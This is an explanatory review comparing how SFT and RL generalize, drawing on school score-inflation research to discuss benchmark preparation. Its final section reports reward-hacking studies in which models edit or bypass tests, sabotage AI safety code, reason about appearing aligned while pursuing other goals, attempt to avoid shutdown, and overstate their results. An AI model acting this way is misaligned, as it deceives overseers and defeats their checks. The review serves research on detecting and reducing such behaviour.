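| Training | Sokoban: numbers as labels | Sokoban: two boxes | Cards: face cards worth 7 | Cards: worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
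|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 35% | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 89% | 33% | 70% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, reasoning | 80% | 57% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 98% | 58% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| RL | 69% | 36% | 87% | 80% | 22% |

Varying the instructions solved the problem of new labels, as we would expect from the research on students when a fixed routine stops working. It did not help with harder puzzles. Lin and colleagues say varied instructions resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but in the original card-game test, where face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13, they raised success only from 6% to 7%. Numbers above 10 were new to the model, and it needed reasoning to handle them.

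They also tested whether keeping the model close to its starting point would help, by adding a KL penalty to SFT. For Llama, a strong penalty raised success with numbered labels from 0% to 44% but lowered success on ordinary puzzles from 92% to 78%. With varied instructions, it achieved 91% on both.

The comparison with RL is less convincing. The reasoning used for SFT came from another model that had undergone RL on the same tasks, so this SFT partly imitated what RL had produced. In Sokoban, RL gave full reward only for the expert's move, which removes its supposed advantage of rewarding any good route. RL also got Llama to only 43% on the ordinary puzzles, against 99% for SFT with reasoning, so its low scores on the variants are weak evidence about generalization. The card game is a fairer comparison, and there Llama still did better on five-card problems with RL (37%) than with SFT and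 both changes (23%). For every method, the researchers chose the model version with the best average test results, which a developer can't do for unforeseen changes to the task.

### Longer training and better solutions

Many comparisons may also stop SFT too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. They started from pretrained models that had not yet learned to act as chat assistants, which makes it easier to tell new learning from the loss of earlier training. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had improved a lot at mathematics but little at some other tasks, and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the starting model at all of these.

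They then changed the solutions and kept the training schedule the same:

| Solutions in training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Final explanations only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
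| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

SFT on the human solutions looks as narrow as its critics say. The arithmetic game result is more surprising. The game covers almost no mathematics, yet training on reasoning about it helped with code and science more than training on clean explanations of varied mathematics problems did. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general procedures such as checking a result and backtracking.

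More variety didn't always help. With the same number of updates and batch size, training on 2,500 problems eight times gave 59.9% on the science test, while training on 20,000 problems once gave 46.8%. Training on all 20,000 problems eight times, in larger batches, gave 63.3%, so variety helped once the model had repeated the problems enough to learn from them. Model size also mattered, as a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote long responses after the same training but gained little or got worse on every test.

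When Ren and colleagues compared SFT and RL using the same problems and number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT has a general advantage, since the two methods used different amounts of computation. SFT also used solutions from a larger model, whereas the model trained with RL had to find its own.

Training on the long reasoning taught the models a skill that generalized widely, but it also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. After this training, 67.3% of responses included a self-justification such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training on the final explanations and 6.3% before training.

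### How many methods the examples cover

Typical comparisons also give RL more examples than SFT. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that RL might train on eight attempts at each problem while SFT gets one correct solution. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem did worse.

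SFT performed slightly worse than RL when trained on as many correct attempts as RL had used, about 39,000. When trained on as many attempts as RL had used in total, 138,000, it matched or beat RL, even though about 70% of those examples ended in a wrong answer. Hou and colleagues think attempts with wrong answers still contain useful steps. SFT on the best mixture of data beat RL, but 90% of that data came from the RL-trained model.

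Some of the gap may reflect the format of the answers more than reasoning. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, one SFT model scored 1.1% and the RL model 45.7%. A score so far below chance suggests the SFT model often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. Another model identified 138 methods in the training attempts, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on larger datasets also used rare methods more often in the tests and solved more questions with them. Larger datasets differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the rare methods caused the improvement.

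A theorem about a much simpler task supports the idea. Each training question contains $K$ clues, and each clue leads to a different right answer, which stands for a solution method. One answer is common in the SFT data and the others are rare. Each test question contains only one of the clues, so only one answer is right.

- If every answer needed in the test makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to its question, imitation generalizes, and its error shrinks at least as fast as $1/K^3$.
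- If every answer needed makes up at most $1/K$, imitation gives the right answer no more than half the time.
- RL generalizes in both cases.

With 1,000 methods, the required share, $1/\log K$, is about 14.5%, so at most six methods can meet this condition. The theorem therefore guarantees success for only a few well-covered methods, however much data there is. It gives no result for shares between the two limits.

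The assumptions also favour RL. The network has a single attention layer and is trained with a single update. Its output layer is fixed and already connects every clue to the right answer, so training only has to teach the network to attend to the clues. RL uses the exact average reward, so it never has to find a right answer by trial and error. The network also starts with no preference among the methods and learns them all equally, unlike the real model in which Cheng and colleagues saw the range of methods shrink.

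### The signal or the examples?

The clearest way to separate the effect of the loss from that of the examples is to keep the imitation loss and change only the examples. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) did this by rewriting expert solutions. A program repeatedly proposes a rewrite that preserves the expert's information, then accepts or rejects it based partly on how likely the starting model would be to produce it, so the solutions gradually become more like the model's own. On chemistry problems, ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the rewritten solutions taught the new task better and preserved more of the model's existing abilities than either SFT on the originals or a method that trained on the model's own attempts.

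How well RL generalizes also depends on the training examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves, for a simplified task, that rewarding final answers leads to a general procedure only if training includes enough simple problems. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) kept the RL stage the same and varied the solutions that models imitated beforehand. Imitating diverse solutions raised the share of problems a model solved within eight attempts by 16.9 percentage points in environments absent from the imitation stage.

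Most of the measured difference between RL and imitation therefore seems to come from the training examples, and little from the choice between a reward and an imitation loss. Variety is only part of what makes the examples good. It accounted for nearly all of the improvement when Sokoban's labels changed, but almost none when the puzzles got harder. Written reasoning helped more with the harder puzzles. Whether the answers resembled the model's own mattered most for keeping old abilities. No experiment here varies all of these factors independently, so we can't assign each a single percentage.

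RL's practical advantage is that it produces suitable examples automatically, generating several attempts at each problem and new ones as the model changes. Behaviour that the model rarely produces remains a problem for RL, as *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) notes. Expert solutions can supply that behaviour, and a developer who has them can get much of RL's benefit by training on them for long enough, with varied instructions and the reasoning included.

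## What happens when training aims at a known test?

Teachers and AI developers often know which test will be used to judge their results. A teacher whose school depends on one exam can plan lessons around it, and a developer can choose training data with a particular benchmark (a public test for comparing models) in mind. Scores may then rise because the student or model has become better at the subject, or only because it has become better at that test. Education researchers call it score inflation when scores on a test rise more than the ability it is meant to measure.

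To estimate score inflation, they use a second test of the same ability, one that nobody has prepared for:

$$\text{inflation} \approx \text{gain on the test that counts} - \text{gain on the second test}$$

If two tests use the same scale and scores rise by 10 points on the first and 4 on the second, about 6 points of the first gain are specific to that test. This estimate assumes that the tests cover the same ability and that students' effort doesn't change on only one of them. The second test can be harder, because a constant difference in difficulty cancels out when we compare gains.

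### An old test, four years later

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor American school district that took part anonymously. Until 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice exam, Test C. In 1987, it switched to a similar exam, Test B. The district published each school's results, and people there believed the exam had serious consequences. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third-grade students in 36 schools.

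The table shows the typical school's mathematics score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7, meaning the seventh month of third grade, was the national average for the time of year when students took the test.

| Year | Test | Typical school's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, then the district's own test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

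The published results showed a drop when the new test arrived, followed by a full recovery. On the old test, however, the typical school's score had fallen by about four months. Teachers had probably stopped preparing students for Test C, so skills that mattered only on that test may have faded. The lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that students knew less mathematics than in 1986.

About 750 students took both tests in 1990. Koretz and colleagues adjusted the results because the publishers had set the national averages for the two tests in different years.

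| Subject | Median student's national percentile on Test B | On Test C |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 51 |
| Vocabulary | 48 | 35 |
| Reading | 42 | 38 |

In mathematics, the median student seemed well above average on Test B, the test that counted, but about average on the other test. The gap between the two tests was much smaller in reading. Reading scores on Test B had barely risen since 1987, so there was less of a gain to inflate.

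Students might have done worse on Test C because it had no consequences for them. To check this, the researchers waited a few weeks after the real exam and gave another group a parallel form of Test B, which is a version built to the same design. Scores on the two versions were within two percentile points of each other in every subject. Extra practice could have offset lower effort, but a large loss of effort seems unlikely.

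The same check also helps answer Phelps's objection, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, that lax test security explains inflated scores better than high stakes do. If teachers had leaked the questions or corrected students' answers, scores should also have dropped on the parallel form. But the check involved only about 135 students in one district, so it can't rule out cheating elsewhere. Phelps also criticises the study for hiding the identity of the district and its tests.

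Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that covered the content of Test B with other kinds of questions, including open-ended ones. Such questions are harder, so the researchers used students in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. After this adjustment, students still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 lower in reading than they had on Test B.

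### Texas and Chicago

In Texas, students had to pass a state exam, the TAAS, to graduate from high school. The results also affected teachers' and principals' evaluations, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no consequences for students or schools. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders rose by 0.31 of a standard deviation on the TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic students gained more on the TAAS, up to 0.49, but students of colour as a group gained 0.15 on NAEP. Less than half of the rise on the TAAS therefore appeared on NAEP.

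The gap between black and white students shrank on the TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the TAAS gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Some students had reached the top of the TAAS scale, which may have narrowed the gap artificially. Klein and colleagues think that schools with many poor and minority students may also have spent more time preparing for the TAAS. Koretz and colleagues had expected something similar, but found almost no link between a school's ethnic composition and the change in its scores on the old test.

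Texas students made more genuine progress in fourth-grade mathematics. Their NAEP scores rose 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, clearly more than scores rose nationally. Their TAAS scores rose even more over an overlapping period.

Klein and colleagues didn't establish what caused the discrepancy, but they suggest narrow preparation, since the state released its questions each year and the next exam looked much like the last. In results from about 2,000 students in 20 schools, a school's average TAAS mathematics score was closely related to its average TAAS reading score (a correlation of 0.85) but unrelated to its score on another mathematics test (0.02). Differences in how much schools prepared for the TAAS could explain this pattern, but the 20 schools weren't a representative sample.

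Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes an apparent conflict between two RAND reports, the one by Klein and colleagues and an earlier one that praised Texas for its NAEP results. The earlier report compared states after adjusting for students' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues compared two tests within Texas. Texas could have taught its students better than most states did even if its own exam overstated their progress.

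In 1996–97, Chicago began requiring third-, sixth- and eighth-graders to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. It also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached the national average in reading. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) found that by 2000 scores were about 0.30 of a standard deviation higher in mathematics, and 0.20 higher in reading, than earlier trends and students' backgrounds predicted. Other large cities in the region had no such rise.

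Students also took a state exam that did not affect promotion or probation. Their scores on it continued to rise, but without a comparable jump. Once Jacob accounted for earlier trends, the policy's estimated effect on state exam scores was slightly negative.

Before 1995, schools had treated the state exam as the important one, because newspapers published its results and the state later used them to put weak schools on a watch list. Some of the earlier rise in state exam scores may therefore have been inflation too, which complicates the comparison. If so, progress on the state exam would have looked slower once schools turned their attention to the Iowa test, even if students were learning just as much.

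Jacob compared students' answers to identical questions on the Iowa test before and after the policy. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on complex ones, such as estimation and word problems. On computation with fractions, it rose by 5.7 points. The state exam had fewer pure computation questions, which may be why the gains didn't carry over to it.

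In reading, by contrast, all types of question improved about equally, but correct answers rose by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the exam and only 3.6 on the first fifth. Students seem to have concentrated for longer, so some of the gain came from effort on the day. Guessing would account for only 10% to 15% of the gains, even if students had guessed at random on every extra question they answered.

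### Secret topics and predictable ones

Economists have used simple models to work out when a known test reduces learning. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares teaching to the test with speeding. If the police announce which stretches of road they will watch, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide the risk of a fine is too small to matter.

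Suppose that a course has 100 topics, that the exam covers 20 of them, and that a student earns 1 point for each tested topic they know. If the topics are secret, each one has a 20% chance of being on the exam, so studying it is worth 0.2 points on average. A student will study it only if the effort costs less than that:

$$\text{cost of studying a topic} < \text{chance that it is tested} \times 1$$

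| | Student whose cost is 0.1 per topic | Student whose cost is 0.5 per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Exam topics secret | Studies all 100 | Studies none |
| Exam topics announced | Studies those 20 | Studies those 20 |

In a class split evenly between students who find learning hard and more able students, students learn an average of 50 topics if the teacher keeps what the test covers secret, and 20 if the teacher announces it. But with secrecy, half the class learns nothing. Lazear concludes that teachers should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard and keep the test less specific for more able ones.

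The first student gets full marks whether they know 100 topics or 20. A perfect score is therefore better evidence of broad knowledge when the topics were secret. The example treats topics as separate facts, each requiring its own effort to learn. A student who works out how topics are related may find later ones easier, which would make broad study more attractive than the example suggests.

Keeping an exam secret has little effect if students and teachers can predict it. If one topic appears in 90% of exams and another in 5%, studying the first is worth 0.9 points on average and studying the second 0.05. Both students in the example would study the first topic and ignore the second, even if nobody had told them what the exam would cover. Marton's readers also adapted to questions they could predict.

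Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, studied state exams from the years after No Child Left Behind, a 2001 federal law, made annual testing compulsory. Each state listed the skills students were supposed to learn, but its exams regularly tested some and left out others. Students did better on questions about skills that had made up a larger share of earlier exams. Jennings and Bearak take this as a sign that teachers concentrated on the predictable skills. But exam writers may have favoured the most important skills, which teachers would have emphasised anyway.

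Holmström and Milgrom had studied a more general problem in 1991. As Jacob summarises it, strong incentives lead people to focus on the parts of a job that are easiest to observe. Suppose that a teacher has ten hours to divide between computation and problem-solving, that students' skill in each grows with the square root of the hours, and that the teacher cares about both equally. The teacher will spend five hours on each. If a test then doubles the value of computation to the teacher, the best division becomes eight hours and two:

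| | Hours on each | Computation skill | Problem-solving skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Test of computation | 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |

The test score rises by 26%, while total skill falls by 5%. Holmström and Milgrom argued that in such cases a fixed salary can work better than a bonus for the part of the job that is easy to measure.

Chicago's results fit the first half of this prediction better than the second. Mathematics and reading scores rose roughly two to four times as much as science and social studies scores, which also rose even though they didn't count. The example assumes that the teacher always works ten hours, but Chicago's policy may have made teachers and students work harder. Jacob also found that schools responded to the policy by placing more students in special education, which exempted many weaker students from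 taking the exam or having their scores reported.

### Developers who prepare for benchmarks

A model's developer, not the model, decides whether to prepare it for a benchmark. In Lazear's terms, a published benchmark is an exam with announced topics, and the cost of studying a topic is what the developer pays to build training tasks on it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this affects how developers use RL. He was trying to explain why models that did well on difficult tests still made strange mistakes in ordinary work. His example was a model that fixes one bug in a program by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

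Sutskever said early pretraining involved little choice because developers used all the text they could get. For RL, they have to decide which environments (tasks and the programs that score them) to build. They want good evaluation results when they release the model, so they take ideas for environments from the evaluations. Patel remarked that this made the researchers the real reward hackers. Sutskever thought the choice of environments could explain much of the puzzle if models also generalize poorly from what they practise.

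Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

The comparison shows why equal scores can be misleading, but it doesn't show that practice does harm. The second student needed much less practice to reach a similar level, so they probably had more general ability to begin with. Another 9,900 hours of practice might not reduce that ability. To show that training aimed at a benchmark makes models worse at other work, we would need to compare models that differ only in that training.

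In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied how preparing models for a test affects comparisons between them. They distinguished training on the test questions, which is cheating, from training on the kind of task in the test, which is legitimate but gives prepared models an advantage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, newer open models outperformed older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task-related examples, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

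Koretz and colleagues controlled for preparation by choosing a test for which nobody had prepared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same preparation. Their result is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerns models from before developers made heavy use of RL with verifiable rewards. It does show that we can't tell from a higher benchmark score alone whether a new model is more capable or better prepared, though it doesn't show that later progress was an illusion.

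Developers can also inflate scores by choosing which results to publish. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and the random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, even though no version has learned anything from the test.

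A second way to test models is to alter the questions. Huang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, so that the original solution method failed. Accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and by 12.9 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In some cases, the models applied the original method without checking whether it still worked.

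The rewritten problems were also harder, so not all of the drop was inflation. Koretz and colleagues had accounted for differences in difficulty between their two tests by using other districts to match the scores. Researchers could do something similar by giving both versions of a problem to people who had seen neither.

### New tasks and open problems

Mathematics competitions provide new questions every year. In spring 2025, Petrov and colleagues had experts mark models' written solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the problems came out. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and the other models earned less than 5%, although some of them did well in competitions that required only a final answer. By July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, again with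 full proofs. The spring results showed a real weakness, but the leading companies overcame it within a few months.

Later evidence comes from tasks even less like prepared questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025.

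If the earlier gains had come mainly from preparation for METR's old tasks, models should have done badly on the new ones. They didn't, which is strong evidence that their ability really increased. However, the new tasks are similar to the old ones, so they are closer to Koretz and colleagues' parallel form than to a different test. The results can rule out memorization of the old tasks as the explanation, but they can't show how far the improvement extends beyond this kind of work.

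METR also used tasks that call for more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't show that preparation caused the weakness, because judgment might be harder for models whatever their training. The second-test method compares gains, and Kinniment and colleagues found gains on hard-to-score tasks too.

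Gains in mathematics also include results that no developer could have trained a model on, because nobody had found them before. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported one from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores each version. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969.

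This is evidence against the idea that training on known problems teaches models only to repeat known solutions. People chose the problem and supplied the evaluator, so the result doesn't measure what the models could do alone. A program scored the system's attempts, as in many RL tasks, so the result is better evidence about mathematics than about work where success is hard to define.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the SDPO paper, and they could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

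GPT-5.6 Sol's best effort achieved 15% of the improvement that SDPO had produced, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. The task has a measurable outcome, but that isn't enough to make it easy for models. Each experiment is slow and expensive, which limits how much a model can try during the test and how much developers can train on such tasks.

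However, the human technique, SDPO, is a demanding standard. Researchers published it because it worked, and many other projects fail. A typical research team given the same task might also achieve much less than SDPO's full gain. The test therefore shows that these models couldn't reliably match a successful piece of research, but it doesn't measure how they compare with an average researcher.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly targeted both subjects, and a program can easily check answers in them. Progress didn't speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on that kind of work, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning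 models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change.

This pattern fits Sutskever's argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that RL works best where answers are easy to check. To distinguish the two, a developer could train similar models on different sets of checkable tasks and test them all on the same new work. Each model should do best on work like its own training tasks if the choice of benchmark matters most, whereas if ease of checking matters most, all the models should improve on checkable work and lag elsewhere.

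For students, Klein and colleagues recommend regular audit tests, which are outside exams used to check whether gains on the main exam are real. Auditing is easier in some ways with models, because a developer can give the same fixed model both tests with the same amount of computing time, whereas students may try harder on the test that counts.

Keeping the second test unfamiliar is harder with models than with students. Two newer models that Epoch AI tested already knew about SDPO, so we can't tell from their better results whether they would have invented it. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, an old exam became useful as a second test because teachers had stopped preparing students for it. A published benchmark is less likely to become useful again, because its questions can remain in the text that developers use to train each new model.

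## Do models trained to satisfy a grader learn good conduct?

Benchmarks mostly measure ability, but developers also want models to be honest, follow instructions and avoid harm. They train for good conduct with much the same methods they use to train ability, so a good score raises the same doubt about what the model has learned.

Suppose that a model has to fix a program, and a grader (here, a checking program) gives it a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. A model that rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program is reward hacking. Training on many such tasks could leave a model with any of three rules:

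| Situation | Narrow trick: edit the tests | General aim: do what the grader rewards | Intended aim: do what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can edit the tests | Edits the tests | Edits the tests | Fixes the program |
| The tests are thorough and locked | Gains nothing from the trick | Fixes the program | Fixes the program |
| The task is impossible, and the grader rewards admitting it | Edits the tests if it can | Admits it | Admits it |

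*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the general aim reward-seeking. In the last two rows, reward-seeking and the intended aim lead to the same action, so a reward based on the model's actions there cannot favour either aim.

### When cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in training documents or in the prompt. They then used RL to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew could be exploited in these ways. One exploit ended the program early with the exit code that normally means success, so the grader counted tests that had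 never run as passed.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse on unrelated tests, although nobody had trained it to do anything else wrong. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of attempts. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to look well behaved while having other goals.

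Sabotage earned no reward in those tests, so neither a narrow trick nor reward-seeking explains all of this behavior. A common explanation is that pretraining text links deliberate cheating with other bad conduct. Training that makes a model more likely to cheat may then strengthen internal features that also produce that other conduct, so the model learns something more like a general character than a specific rule.

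Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved on tasks that involved tools. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem. More varied safety training helped.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues, found a similar spread without RL. The researchers fine-tuned models to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem to suit a crude scoring rule. The models then cheated in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1, the largest model, also gave dangerous advice, wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid shutdown, though the examples contained none of this behavior. Because the training used no reward, imitating the cheating must have been enough to cause the spread, at least in that model.

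Researchers supplied the ideas for cheating in both studies, but *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested whether models find exploits without instructions. It used four games with built-in loopholes. One let the model interfere with its own reward, for example, and another let it evaluate itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes. Cheating is also common in current models. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

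### Telling a model that the exploit is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues limited the spread from cheating to other misconduct by adding a line to the training prompt that said exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

The grader gave the same reward for the same program in both cases, and only the meaning of the exploit differed. Similarly, students may study differently for the same exam depending on what they think it rewards. But the instruction to the model changed what it learned from cheating, not whether it cheated. Once the prompt permits the exploit, using it is consistent with obedience, so training can raise the model's score without making it less obedient.

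Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related argument about which motives training favours. Suppose that cheating earns an average reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.6. Without permission to cheat, a model that tries to do what its developers want works honestly and earns 0.6, while a model that seeks reward cheats and earns 1, so training favours reward-seeking. With permission, both models cheat and earn 1, so the reward creates no pressure to replace the better motive of doing what developers want.

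Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy. They cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common remedies can leave behind misconduct that appears only in certain contexts. A developer who wants a useful programming assistant also has to stop the cheating itself.

Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, the method confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters and deletes them after training. This can also remove cheating that the monitor never caught, presumably because both kinds of cheating come to depend on those parameters. The tests so far have used only small models and simple monitors.

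Developers can also design rewards that are harder to exploit. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model, the auditor, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, using two different methods, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but they still had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare.

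### Do models learn to please the grader?

The spread of misconduct shows that models can learn more than a narrow trick, but it doesn't show whether they care about satisfying a grader. A model's written reasoning can't settle this, because the model may act on what it knows about the grader without mentioning it. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of the grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model had written nothing about grading.

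Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed. "Belief" here means information the model acts on. Describing the grader in the prompt would have been simpler, but recent models more often show signs of recognizing tests. GPT-5.5 treated one such description as a test and wrote its code to suit the users.

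So the researchers put the information into training documents, generating thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers about, for example, a world in which OpenAI's grader favours double quotation marks in code and users favour single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

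The preferences had to conflict because a model may assume that different parties want the same thing. In an earlier attempt, the researchers taught a model only that European law preferred a certain coding style. The model, which had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

To compare the two copies, Højmark and colleagues used the difference in log-odds:

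$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}-\log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

Here $r_1$ is the share of programs with double quotes when the grader favours them, and $r_2$ is the share when the grader favours single quotes. For example, hypothetical shares of 80% and 30% give a log-odds gap of about 2.2. The gap would be zero if the model's choice of quotes did not depend on who wanted which style. Log-odds are useful because a style that a model already uses almost always, or almost never, has little room to change in percentage points.

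The researchers first tried the method on three models, having trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which on average sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and the training to please users had been the least effective of the three.

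They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single RL run that was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so greater responsiveness to documents in general can't be the whole explanation. But the increase was clear in only two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and more mixed in the other two.

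Quotation marks are morally neutral, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then received a task it could complete only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
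| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version did what the grader wanted in 87% of attempts in the first case and 91% in the second, an average of 89%. The early version averaged 58%, not far from the 50% expected from a model that ignored both parties. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

The late version broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. The large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version's honesty therefore seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would score well, which is worrying for situations with no grader or a careless one.

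Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. Across three conflicts over a neutral coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. A model that had learned only to edit tests should not change how it writes loops when the grader's preference changes. gpt-oss-120b therefore seems to have learned something close to reward-seeking, while Kimi K2.5 is harder to distinguish from a model that learned only to edit tests.

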